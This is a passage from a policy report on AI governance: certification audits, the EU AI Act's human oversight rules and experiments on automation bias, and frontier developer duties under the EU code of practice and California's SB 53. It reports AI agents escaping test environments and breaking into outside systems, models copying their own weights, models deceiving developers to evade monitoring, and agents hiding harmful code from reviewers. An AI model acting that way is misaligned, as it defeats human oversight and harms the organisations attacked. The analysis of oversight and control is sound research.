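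A certificate scoped to a company's AI products can leave out a lot of its other AI work. The business software company ServiceNow, for example, limits its certificate to the management system supporting its AI products, which use both its own models and other companies'. A frontier developer with a similar scope could train a research model, possibly its most capable, use it only internally, and keep it outside the certificate. The certificate's existence doesn't rule this out, so a concerned customer or regulator should ask for the scope and the statement of applicability.

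### What a clean audit proves

AWS reported no findings from its first surveillance audit, which it passed in November 2025. Microsoft 365 Copilot's 2026 audit produced no nonconformities and no suggested improvements, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test*. Both companies have large compliance departments and may be well run. But an auditor could also find nothing because the problems lay outside the sample or the company had set itself rules that were easy to follow.

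Certifiers can be more cautious than the companies that advertise their certificates. On Google's certificate for the older quality standard, ISO 9001, EY CertifyPoint (2026) notes the limits of sampling and declines to vouch for the company's performance.

To find out whether certification makes companies better at managing AI, researchers would need to follow certified companies and similar uncertified ones from before the first audit to well after it. Simply comparing the two groups would be misleading if well-run companies were more likely to apply. Researchers would also have to distinguish companies that use their procedures every day from those that return to them only a few weeks before an audit, since both can hold the same certificate.

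### When the use changes but the approval stays

In *Board Oversight of AI*, a 2026 article on the University of Oxford's law blog, Erpenbach raised an objection that applies to any approval based on procedures. A system can keep its approval, documents and place on the risk register while the work it does changes, leaving managers accountable for a use they did not review. A company may adopt a model to summarise documents and later use it to rank or screen them, which carries different legal risks. A supplier's routine update may change how the system behaves without prompting a new review. Staff may also come to defer to a tool meant only to advise them, until human sign-off becomes a formality.

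A defender of certification can reply that the standard already covers this. It has a clause on planning changes, and controls on intended use and on monitoring systems in use. The company must tell its certifier without delay about anything that may affect its ability to keep meeting the standard. Each surveillance audit includes a review of changes, and the auditors' report must cover any significant ones. An auditor who compared the summarising tool's documented purpose with its logs might well find that the company was using it to rank people.

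This reply works best for deliberate changes. A new supplier or a new version leaves a record, such as a contract or a version number, so the auditor can check whether the company reviewed it. Microsoft passed the 2026 audit while adding Anthropic's Claude models to Copilot, according to Neowin's *Microsoft 365 Copilot clears AI security audit once again*, and Help Net Security includes supplier management among the areas that the certification evaluates. So Copilot's existing certificate did not exempt a large change from the process. The clean result is evidence that Microsoft followed its procedures, but it is much weaker evidence about how the new models changed Copilot's answers.

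Gradual changes are harder to catch. Suppose recruiters use an AI tool to summarise job applications. At first they also read each application, but a year later they read only the summaries. Nobody decided to make this change, so nobody thinks to report it. The certification rules give examples of changes that a company must report, such as new owners, new key staff, a different scope of operations and major changes to processes. A slow shift in habits resembles none of these. An auditor could still find it by watching the recruiters work for a morning, but a surveillance audit covers only part of the management system and may not include them. A frontier developer could have the same problem if an internal coding assistant gradually took over much of the work of building its successor.

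The company that holds the certificate may also not be the one that has changed how it uses the AI. If the recruiters work for a Microsoft customer and use Copilot, Microsoft's auditors have no reason to visit them. Microsoft's certificate would remain valid however much the recruiters came to rely on the tool.

Erpenbach wants to keep procedural controls and add what she calls functional continuity review. Managers would regularly confirm that a system still shapes the same decision, with the same risk, as when they approved it, and would treat major model updates, new suppliers and new integrations as possible reasons to reopen the approval. A company could write this review into its own procedures under ISO/IEC 42001. Auditors would then have grounds to check it, because stage 2 tests whether a company does what its procedures require. The review would need evidence of what people do,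 or it would become another form to sign. For example, the company could measure how often the recruiters open an application before rejecting it.

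## The EU AI Act's human oversight duty and what experiments show

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. Its most detailed duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, assess borrowers, support police work or help run critical infrastructure. AI Verify and ISO/IEC 42001 are voluntary, but a company that breaks the Act's rules on high-risk systems can face a fine. The maximum is normally €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

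One of these rules is that people must be able to oversee a high-risk system while it runs. The rule depends on them noticing when the system goes wrong and doing something about it. In experiments that tested whether people do this, they often failed.

### What overseers must be able to do

The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market or into use under their own name, and deployers, who use it. A bank that built its own model to screen loan applications would be both.

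The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. It must build in the necessary measures where that is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
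2. remain aware that they may over-trust the system (automation bias);
3. interpret the output correctly;
4. decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

An inspector can check the override and the stop button by using them. It is much harder to check whether a loan officer understands the model's limits or remains aware of her tendency to agree with it. A stop button would also be of little use to the bank, because it no longer has enough underwriters to work without its model.

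A stricter rule covers remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20 of every 100 false matches. If they judge independently, both will confirm about 4 of the 100. If the second reviewer can see that the first agreed, or if both trust the system's confidence score, the number could be much closer to 20. Police, border, migration and asylum authorities may skip the second check where it is treated as disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match could lead to an arrest.

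The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to choose overseers with competence, training and authority, and to give them "the necessary support". The bank's two loan officers have the authority to reverse a decision, but very little time for each application. A supervisor could argue that this is not enough support, though the Act sets no minimum time or maximum workload and leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when they follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

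### Where managers come in

The duty on managers applies to providers. The European Commission's *Article 17* requires a written quality management system that covers testing, data, risk management, and incident reporting, among other things. The system must include an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff in each of these areas. AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, spends about seven pages on this framework in its *Quality management system guideline*.

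A provider could still comply by drawing up a careful role chart. Article 17 does not require it to name one person who can refuse a release, and fines under the Act fall on the company rather than on a manager who neglected their duties. In this report's terms, the accountability framework is closer to internal governance than to management accountability. Banks and other financial institutions can meet most of Article 17 by following the governance rules that already apply to them, some of which hold individual managers accountable.

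### A file that the provider checks itself

Before selling a high-risk system or putting it into use, the provider must show that the system complies with the Act. The main evidence is the technical documentation, which describes how the system works, how the provider tested it and what human oversight it needs. The responsible people must date and sign the test reports. The system must also record events automatically, and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. For remote biometric identification, the logs must identify the people who verified each match. An auditor can use these logs to establish that two people confirmed a match, but can't tell from them how carefully those people checked it.

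For most high-risk systems outside regulated products, the provider then assesses itself. The Future of Life Institute's copy of *Annex VI* sets out three steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and verifies that its development process and its monitoring after launch match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark, and registers the system. No outsider has to examine the bank's model before launch, so this compulsory procedure involves less outside scrutiny than the voluntary ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, for which an auditor visits the company.

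Biometric systems may need an outside examiner, known as a notified body. A provider may choose self-assessment only if it has applied harmonised standards (European standards written to support a particular law) or official substitutes for them. Otherwise it must follow the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*, in which the notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. The notified body can demand further evidence or run its own tests if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. Outside checks of biometric systems may therefore become less common once the missing harmonised standards are ready.

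AI built into regulated products such as medical devices goes through the existing procedures for those products, which often involve a notified body.

Authorities can also investigate after launch. The 2026 amendments gave the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, sole responsibility for most systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. This would include a hiring tool that a frontier developer built on its own model and sold. The AI Office can enter the provider's premises, copy its records, question its staff and order access to the system. Providers have separate duties for the general-purpose models themselves, and a code of practice sets out the safety duties in detail.

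### New dates and unfinished standards

Companies do not yet have to follow any of these high-risk rules. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but a law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them a few days before the deadline. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late standards and delays in setting up national authorities as the reasons, since these made compliance more burdensome than expected.

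According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including hiring, credit scoring and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market or in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private employer that starts using a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep using it for years without appointing a competent overseer under Article 26, as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

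The Omnibus also softened a general duty on AI literacy. Companies used to have to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. They now have to take measures to support that understanding but need not guarantee any particular level. The separate competence requirement for people who oversee high-risk systems remains.

Once the EU has published a harmonised standard's reference in the Official Journal, companies that follow the standard are legally presumed to meet the duties it covers. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, presents EN 18286, the standard for Article 17, as the first to support the Act. The two bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and its reference appeared on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act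 regulatory purposes*. The German engineering association VDE reports that an earlier draft called for companies to make top management responsible and define roles throughout the organisation.

The standard on human oversight is still a draft. DIN published the German edition, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August and accepted public comments until 7 October. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government list, listed the standards on risk management, logging, transparency, bias and cybersecurity as under development too. The logging draft went out for comment in May 2026, more than fifteen months after its target date, according to iTeh Standards. To save time, the standards bodies decided in October 2025 that several delayed drafts could skip the final vote if the comment round went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision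 to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that, under this decision, comments from the round are left for the next version.

The oversight draft goes further than Article 14 in several places. Its contents list, also published by DIN, includes clauses on how fast people must react, what to do when they have too much to watch, and what to do when no human could intervene in time. It also has a clause on keeping biometric reviewers independent of each other, which addresses the weakness in the two-person rule. Another clause covers testing for automation bias, a subject that takes up less than a page of the draft in total.

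### Do people notice when the machine is wrong?

Radiologists are a good group to test because they have long training and a strong reason to be careful. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans on a standard scale of suspicion. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each scan and presented it as the output of an AI system. Of the last 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

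| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The study was small and took place outside normal clinical work. The suggestions were wrong much more often than a hospital would tolerate, so the problem could be worse in practice. A doctor who has seen a tool succeed 500 times in a row has less reason to doubt it than these radiologists had.

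People without expert training can struggle too. Walter (2023), a policy brief on the AI Act, describes an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants could not identify and improve incorrect recommendations from an algorithm.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). In the experiment, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a generic AI that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. They followed the advice in 55 per cent of cases, whichever AI they had. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that human oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic AI.

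This does not necessarily mean that the professionals deferred to the machine. An earlier account of the same project, by the EU Policy Lab (2024), reported that they largely ignored its advice. The two accounts could both be true, because people can agree with advice by coincidence. A recruiter who picks blindly between two applicants will match any recommendation half of the time. The experiment does show that people did not become more sceptical when the advice was unfair. They also brought their own prejudices and tended to accept suggestions that suited them. Replacing the generic AI with the fair one reduced gender bias, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025), but did not remove the effect of the participants' own biases. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

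Even a careful and fair-minded recruiter might have missed the problem, because discrimination is usually a pattern across many decisions. If a tool recommends 60 men and 40 women from two equally qualified groups of 100, each recommendation can look reasonable by itself. An overseer who sees one application at a time has almost no chance of noticing the disparity, while an analyst could find it quickly in a month's results. Article 14's requirement to monitor for anomalies could cover that kind of analysis, but a company that thinks of oversight as a person with an override button may never do it.

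Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two, people alone or AI alone. The shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. So as AI systems improve, an overseer who frequently overrides them on routine cases is increasingly likely to make the results worse. The stronger reason to keep a human overseer is that they might catch a rare, serious failure, which few experiments of this kind measure.

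### How people supervise agents

Coding agents give some evidence from ordinary work, because users can approve each action or let the agent continue alone. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study, examined how people used its agent Claude Code. New users let it run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent after roughly 750 sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the increase may just reflect people finding the setting they prefer.

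Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action in advance to watching and stepping in. It therefore argues against rules that prescribe one pattern of oversight, such as human approval of every action.

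That reading is plausible, and approving hundreds of harmless commands probably does teach people to click without looking. But the figures are weaker evidence of good supervision than they may appear. New users can reject a bad action when the agent asks for approval, while users who have switched approvals off can only interrupt, so the setting alone would cause some increase in interruptions. The study also counts interventions and does not establish how many harmful actions people missed. Anthropic sells the product and benefits if customers find it convenient. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, but this is useful only when an agent is honestly unsure.

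Most of this work is outside the Act's high-risk categories. It still matters for keeping AI under control, because AI developers use coding agents to build their next models, and people do a shrinking share of the research.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

The legal and technology scholar Ben Green thinks that a rule relying on human oversight can do harm if people are poor overseers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people cannot reliably do the oversight these policies ask of them. He also argued that, because everyone assumes people can, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt algorithms that they should have rejected.

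Suppose a city wants to use a model that predicts which families are likely to neglect their children. Critics object that the model is often wrong and that nobody should make such decisions by formula. The city replies that a social worker will review every case. This might be a fair compromise if the social worker could correct the model's errors. If she can't, her review answers the critics without making any family safer, and the model goes ahead with less scrutiny than it would otherwise have had.

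The social worker also becomes the obvious person to blame. When the model wrongly flags a family, the city can point out that she made the final decision, and the company that sold the model can say the model was only meant to advise. Green argues that oversight policies let agencies avoid accountability for the harm in this way. It is harder to trace the mistake to the people who chose the model, set the caseload and ignored the warnings.

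In 2018, Elaine Herzberg became the first pedestrian to die after being hit by a self-driving car, in Arizona. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* recounts that the car had driven itself for under 20 minutes when it alerted the operator, 0.2 seconds before the crash. Nobody could have reacted in that time. American accident investigators found that the operator had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised the developer, Uber, for poor risk assessment and for doing too little about operators' complacency. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and its managers faced no criminal charges. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was at fault, since watching the road was her job, but Uber had given one person a monotonous task that people are known to do badly.

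Defenders of the AI Act can answer part of this criticism. Green was writing about policies in which human oversight was often the main protection. The Act also sets requirements for data, accuracy, robustness and risk management, and Article 14 describes oversight as a way to deal with risks that remain despite them. A provider cannot lawfully sell an inaccurate system just because a person will check the results. Article 26 also puts duties on the deployer, so a company that gave its overseer no training or authority would itself be in breach.

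Another reply is that oversight has purposes other than catching errors. *Better together*, a legal article on fairness under the Act, also treats accountability and empathy as part of fairness. A rejected borrower may want someone who can listen to her circumstances and explain the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the model. A bank could therefore have good reason to keep a human in the process without claiming that the human makes the model safe.

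Green's objection still applies where the provider assesses itself. The provider decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and whether human oversight is enough to deal with it, and it can usually sell the product sooner if it answers yes to both.

### What might make oversight work

Better interfaces can improve human oversight. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, gave 199 people an AI assistant for a task about choosing healthier meals. Some designs made people think before accepting the AI's advice, for example by having them decide before seeing it. These designs reduced over-reliance on wrong advice compared with showing an explanation alongside each suggestion. The designs that helped most were also the ones people liked least, so a company that chose its interface based on staff preference would probably pick a less effective one.

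Training is cheaper to arrange, but a one-hour course on automation bias is unlikely to achieve much. The experienced radiologists did better than the beginners, yet even with years of practice they were wrong on more than half of the misleading cases. Article 14 requires only that overseers can remain aware of the bias, and people who are aware of a bias can still have it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act puts most of the responsibility on providers and does not deal adequately with design and working conditions as causes of the bias. They want the harmonised standards to refer to current research on automation bias, and they want deployers to be held responsible too.

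Selective review gives people fewer decisions and more time for each. In a case study of lending, HIIG, a Berlin institute that researches the internet and society, found that human judgement mattered most in ambiguous cases. If the invented bank cut its officers' queue from 400 applications a day to 100, they would have 9.6 minutes for each instead of 2.4. But they would still never see the model's confident errors. To address this, the bank could add to the queue 20 randomly chosen applications a day from those the model had decided alone. Officers would review 400 of these over 20 working days. If the model were wrong in 1 per cent of its confident decisions, the sample would contain about four errors, enough to prompt questions about the model if the officers recognised them.

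The bank can measure whether they would recognise them. Walter recommends using human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in the case at hand. The Parliament Magazine article called for the Act to make such tests compulsory, and Green proposes that agencies produce evidence that their oversight works, then submit it for public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. The final Act does not explicitly require such tests. But Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and a regulator could reasonably ask a provider for evidence that they can.

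The bank could run a fairly simple test. Over a month, it could add 50 applications whose recommendations it knows are wrong to the officers' normal queue, without telling them which ones and without affecting any real customer. If the officers corrected 15, their true detection rate would probably be between 19 and 44 per cent. The bank would then know that the control usually fails and that its override log had been recording the occasions when it worked. It could redesign the job and test again, or stop relying on the officers and assess whether the model is safe enough without them.

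Such a test covers only the kinds of error that the bank thought to include. Testing people who oversee an agent that might conceal its actions is harder, but possible. A developer could have its engineers, or another AI model, try to get harmful code past the usual reviewers, and count how often they succeed. If the reviewers miss most of the planted changes, there is little reason to expect them to catch those that a more capable agent tries to hide.

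## Duties of frontier developers under the EU code of practice and California law

The EU AI Act also puts duties on the companies that train general-purpose models, whatever their customers later build with them. These duties are heaviest for models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must evaluate such a model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The Act states these duties briefly, and the code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, covers them in more detail.

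Two months later, California's governor signed SB 53, a law on the same subject. Under both the code and SB 53, each company writes its own safety framework and can be in breach if it does not follow that framework.

Companies that sign the EU code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance some other way. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), while Meta declined in 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's safety and security chapter as a minimum standard that goes far beyond what the industry was doing.

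### Commitment 8: who is responsible for severe risk

The safety and security chapter has ten commitments. Commitment 8 is about management, and requires signatories to define who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the company. A company can choose its own arrangement, but the code presumes that it complies if it follows this one:

| Responsibility | Who holds it | In the invented company |
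|---|---|---|
| Oversight of how the company manages the risk | A committee of the board, or another independent body | The board's risk committee |
| Ownership of the risk | Executives who run the research or products that create it | The head of research |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who runs neither research nor products | The head of safety |
| Assurance that the arrangements are adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with an audit team and outside help as appropriate | Nobody yet |

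This is close to the three lines model. It is more specific than the accountability framework Article 17 requires for high-risk systems, because it stops the executive who monitors the risk from also running the work that creates it. If the invented company put its head of safety in charge of product development as well, anyone reading the role chart could see the conflict.

The head of safety would still have no power to refuse a release. Commitment 8 gives him the job of supporting and monitoring risk management, but another part of the code covers the decision to go ahead. It allows a company to develop, sell or use a model only if the company has determined that the risks are acceptable, but the company chooses who makes that decision and writes the criteria. As with Article 17, any fine falls on the company, not the people in the table.

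Commitment 8 also requires boards and executives to make sure these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Safety testers often need the same chips that researchers want for training. An auditor could compare what the testers requested with what they received.

The last part of the commitment is a healthy risk culture. The code suggests signs such as anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, reporting channels that people use, and no retaliation against anyone who takes a concern to the authorities. A survey is better evidence than a written policy because the answers come from staff, who would know, but the company can run the survey itself and choose the questions.

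### What the AI Office receives

A signatory must give the AI Office its unredacted safety framework within five business days of approving it. The framework has to explain how the company judges whether a risk is acceptable, what safeguards it would need at each level of risk, and how it allocates responsibility. It must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached.

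By the time a new model goes on the market, the company must also provide a model report. The report contains a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that argument would no longer hold, the evaluation results, and an account of how the company decided to proceed. For each relevant evaluation, the company must include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. This lets officials read some of the raw evidence, but five examples will usually miss rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of trials, a sample of five has only about a 5 per cent chance of including a case.

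A company must report a serious incident by a deadline that runs from when it learns that its model was involved. It has two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The five-day deadline covers a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of secure storage, which is both a security breach and a loss of control in Bostrom's sense.

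At least once a year, the company must also assess whether its framework is still adequate and whether it has followed the framework, listing any departures and the reasons for them. The code does not explicitly require the company to send this assessment to the AI Office, so officials may have to request it, even though it is the document most likely to record a broken rule.

### What the AI Office can do, and what it has done

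These duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market, and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The AI Office can also ask a company to withdraw or recall a model.

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, which took effect on 10 August, covers the technical means companies must use to give access to a model, the appointment of independent experts, and a company's right to respond to preliminary findings before any fine. An official who doubts a model report can use these powers to have the model tested.

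So far, officials have mostly asked questions. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models carry systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received them and that such requests are a step before any formal investigation. The questions cover how companies secure their models, whether they allow independent testing, and how they monitor models in use.

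The AI Office has also opened a confidential whistleblower channel for people who work with AI developers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. An insider may be the only person who can tell a regulator that a company's head of safety signs documents without scrutinizing them. But the office has few staff to follow up reports. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and Agence Europe put the number working on AI safety at 40 out of 140.

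The first serious test of these powers concerns AI agents that escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In early December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

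OpenAI had also failed to report an earlier incident in May, when its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file the report that the Act requires. The whistleblower channel is useful because a regulator that relies on companies to report their own incidents needs another way to learn about the ones they leave out.

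Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models that are still being tested. The Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is essentially product law, built around the moment of sale. The Commission says the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

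The answer matters for control because duties that begin only when a company sells a model do not cover one that it is still using only internally. The code's wording supports the Commission's position, since signatories promise to assess risk throughout a model's life. But the code exists to show how companies can comply with the Act, so a court might not let it extend the Act's reach.

Even a clear legal victory might not prevent another escape. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company facing restrictions on a model can say it has fixed the problem or switched models. He suggested that regulators specify what they could require, such as cutting off internet access until the company resolves the safety problem. Such a limit would be easier to verify than a promise to manage risk better.

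### How internal audit could fill the assurance role

The invented company has nobody to fill the assurance role in Commitment 8, and real developers may not be much better prepared. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that existing assurance covered company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. Their paper describes possible designs for internal audits that could cover both, but does not test whether audited companies are safer.

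Suppose the company hires a chief auditor who reports to the board's risk committee. She first has to decide what to audit. If she audits the models, she checks whether the safety tests measure what they are meant to and whether the safeguards hold up under attack. This examines the danger most directly, but it needs scarce specialists and can delay releases, and the findings quickly go out of date as people find new ways around the safeguards.

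She could instead audit the systems around the models, including access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response. Auditors with ordinary IT experience can do much of this, and their findings stay valid longer. The findings would show whether the company could detect and contain an agent that broke out of its test environment, but not how likely an agent is to try.

Auditing governance costs the least. The auditor would look at who approved each release, what they knew, and whether anyone could overrule them. But the company could do well on this audit while its safeguards failed, as happened at Equifax. Gomez and colleagues think that auditing at all these levels gives the most robust assurance, at the highest cost. If the company can afford only one audit, auditing the surrounding systems may help most with control, because auditors can test access limits and alarms without trusting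 how the model behaves in an evaluation.

The company next has to decide whether employees or an outside firm will do the audit work. Employees know the company and can see secret material without sending it outside, but the obvious recruits come from the safety team and might end up auditing controls they designed. An outside firm could start sooner and would look more independent, but it would need access to some of the company's most sensitive information and might hope to sell the company other services. Gomez and colleagues think the most flexible arrangement is to keep the chief auditor in-house and hire outside specialists for particular jobs. A company can also change its arrangement later. The British bank Monzo began with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

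Audits of high-risk areas usually happen once a year. Major AI releases come roughly every 110 days, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite, so an annual finding could be three releases old before anyone revisits it. Quarterly audits would help, but they would take time from the safety staff who are preparing the next release. For a sudden problem, such as a model released without the required sign-off, a rapid review can give limited assurance within six to eight weeks.

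Some checks could run continuously. For example, software could compare every release with the folder of signed forms and alert the auditor the same day if a form were missing. This would catch unsigned releases that a sample could miss, but someone would have to audit the software.

The auditor's conclusions also depend on what she can see. Organisation charts, board minutes and written procedures may be enough to judge design effectiveness, but she also needs interviews and incident records to judge operating effectiveness. To check a technical claim, she may need logs, raw test results or access to the model itself, which are also the most attractive targets for theft. A company can reduce this risk by using supervised rooms and time-limited sessions. If it still refuses access, professional standards require her to say she can give only limited assurance.

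### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The heaviest duties apply only to large developers, meaning those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

California law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects its model weights and responds to incidents. It must also describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out the rest of it. The company chooses these practices. The law does not require a board committee, an internal auditor or a separate risk executive, so a short paragraph on governance could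 be enough, whereas Commitment 8 of the EU code describes four roles.

California's law is stronger on internal use. The framework must cover catastrophic risks from models that the company uses itself, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The invented company's sign-off rule would not cover these risks, because it applies only to releases to customers. Large developers must also send summaries of their assessments of these risks to California's Office of Emergency Services, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request, so outsiders have to rely on the office to read them critically.

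Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the definition covers only incidents in which someone has been hurt or a catastrophic risk has materialised. The rest covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. Reporting such deception is one of the few legal duties aimed directly at the control problem. An agent that broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone might fall outside the definition, even though the EU code could require a report within five days.

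SB 53 protects employees responsible for addressing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous internal channel, update them monthly on the status of their report, and inform directors every quarter. SB 53 does not protect an engineer who works on advertising and sees something alarming, though other California whistleblower laws may.

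The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. Only the state's attorney general can seek it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI denied any breach. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. An auditor could verify which safeguards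 OpenAI had in place, but someone would still have to decide which ones the framework required.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows California's law closely after amendments and was due to apply from January 2027. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of California's 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York also assigns oversight to a dedicated office within its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The office may matter more than the higher fines, because someone has to notice when a company isn't following its framework.

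### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, examined what companies' frameworks commit them to. They scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework received between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion, depending on how fully it dealt with it, and firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers weighted the criteria by importance but gave equal weight to four areas: identifying, analysing, treating and governing risks. One researcher scored the first three areas, another scored governance, and two more then reviewed everything.

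| Company | Overall | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

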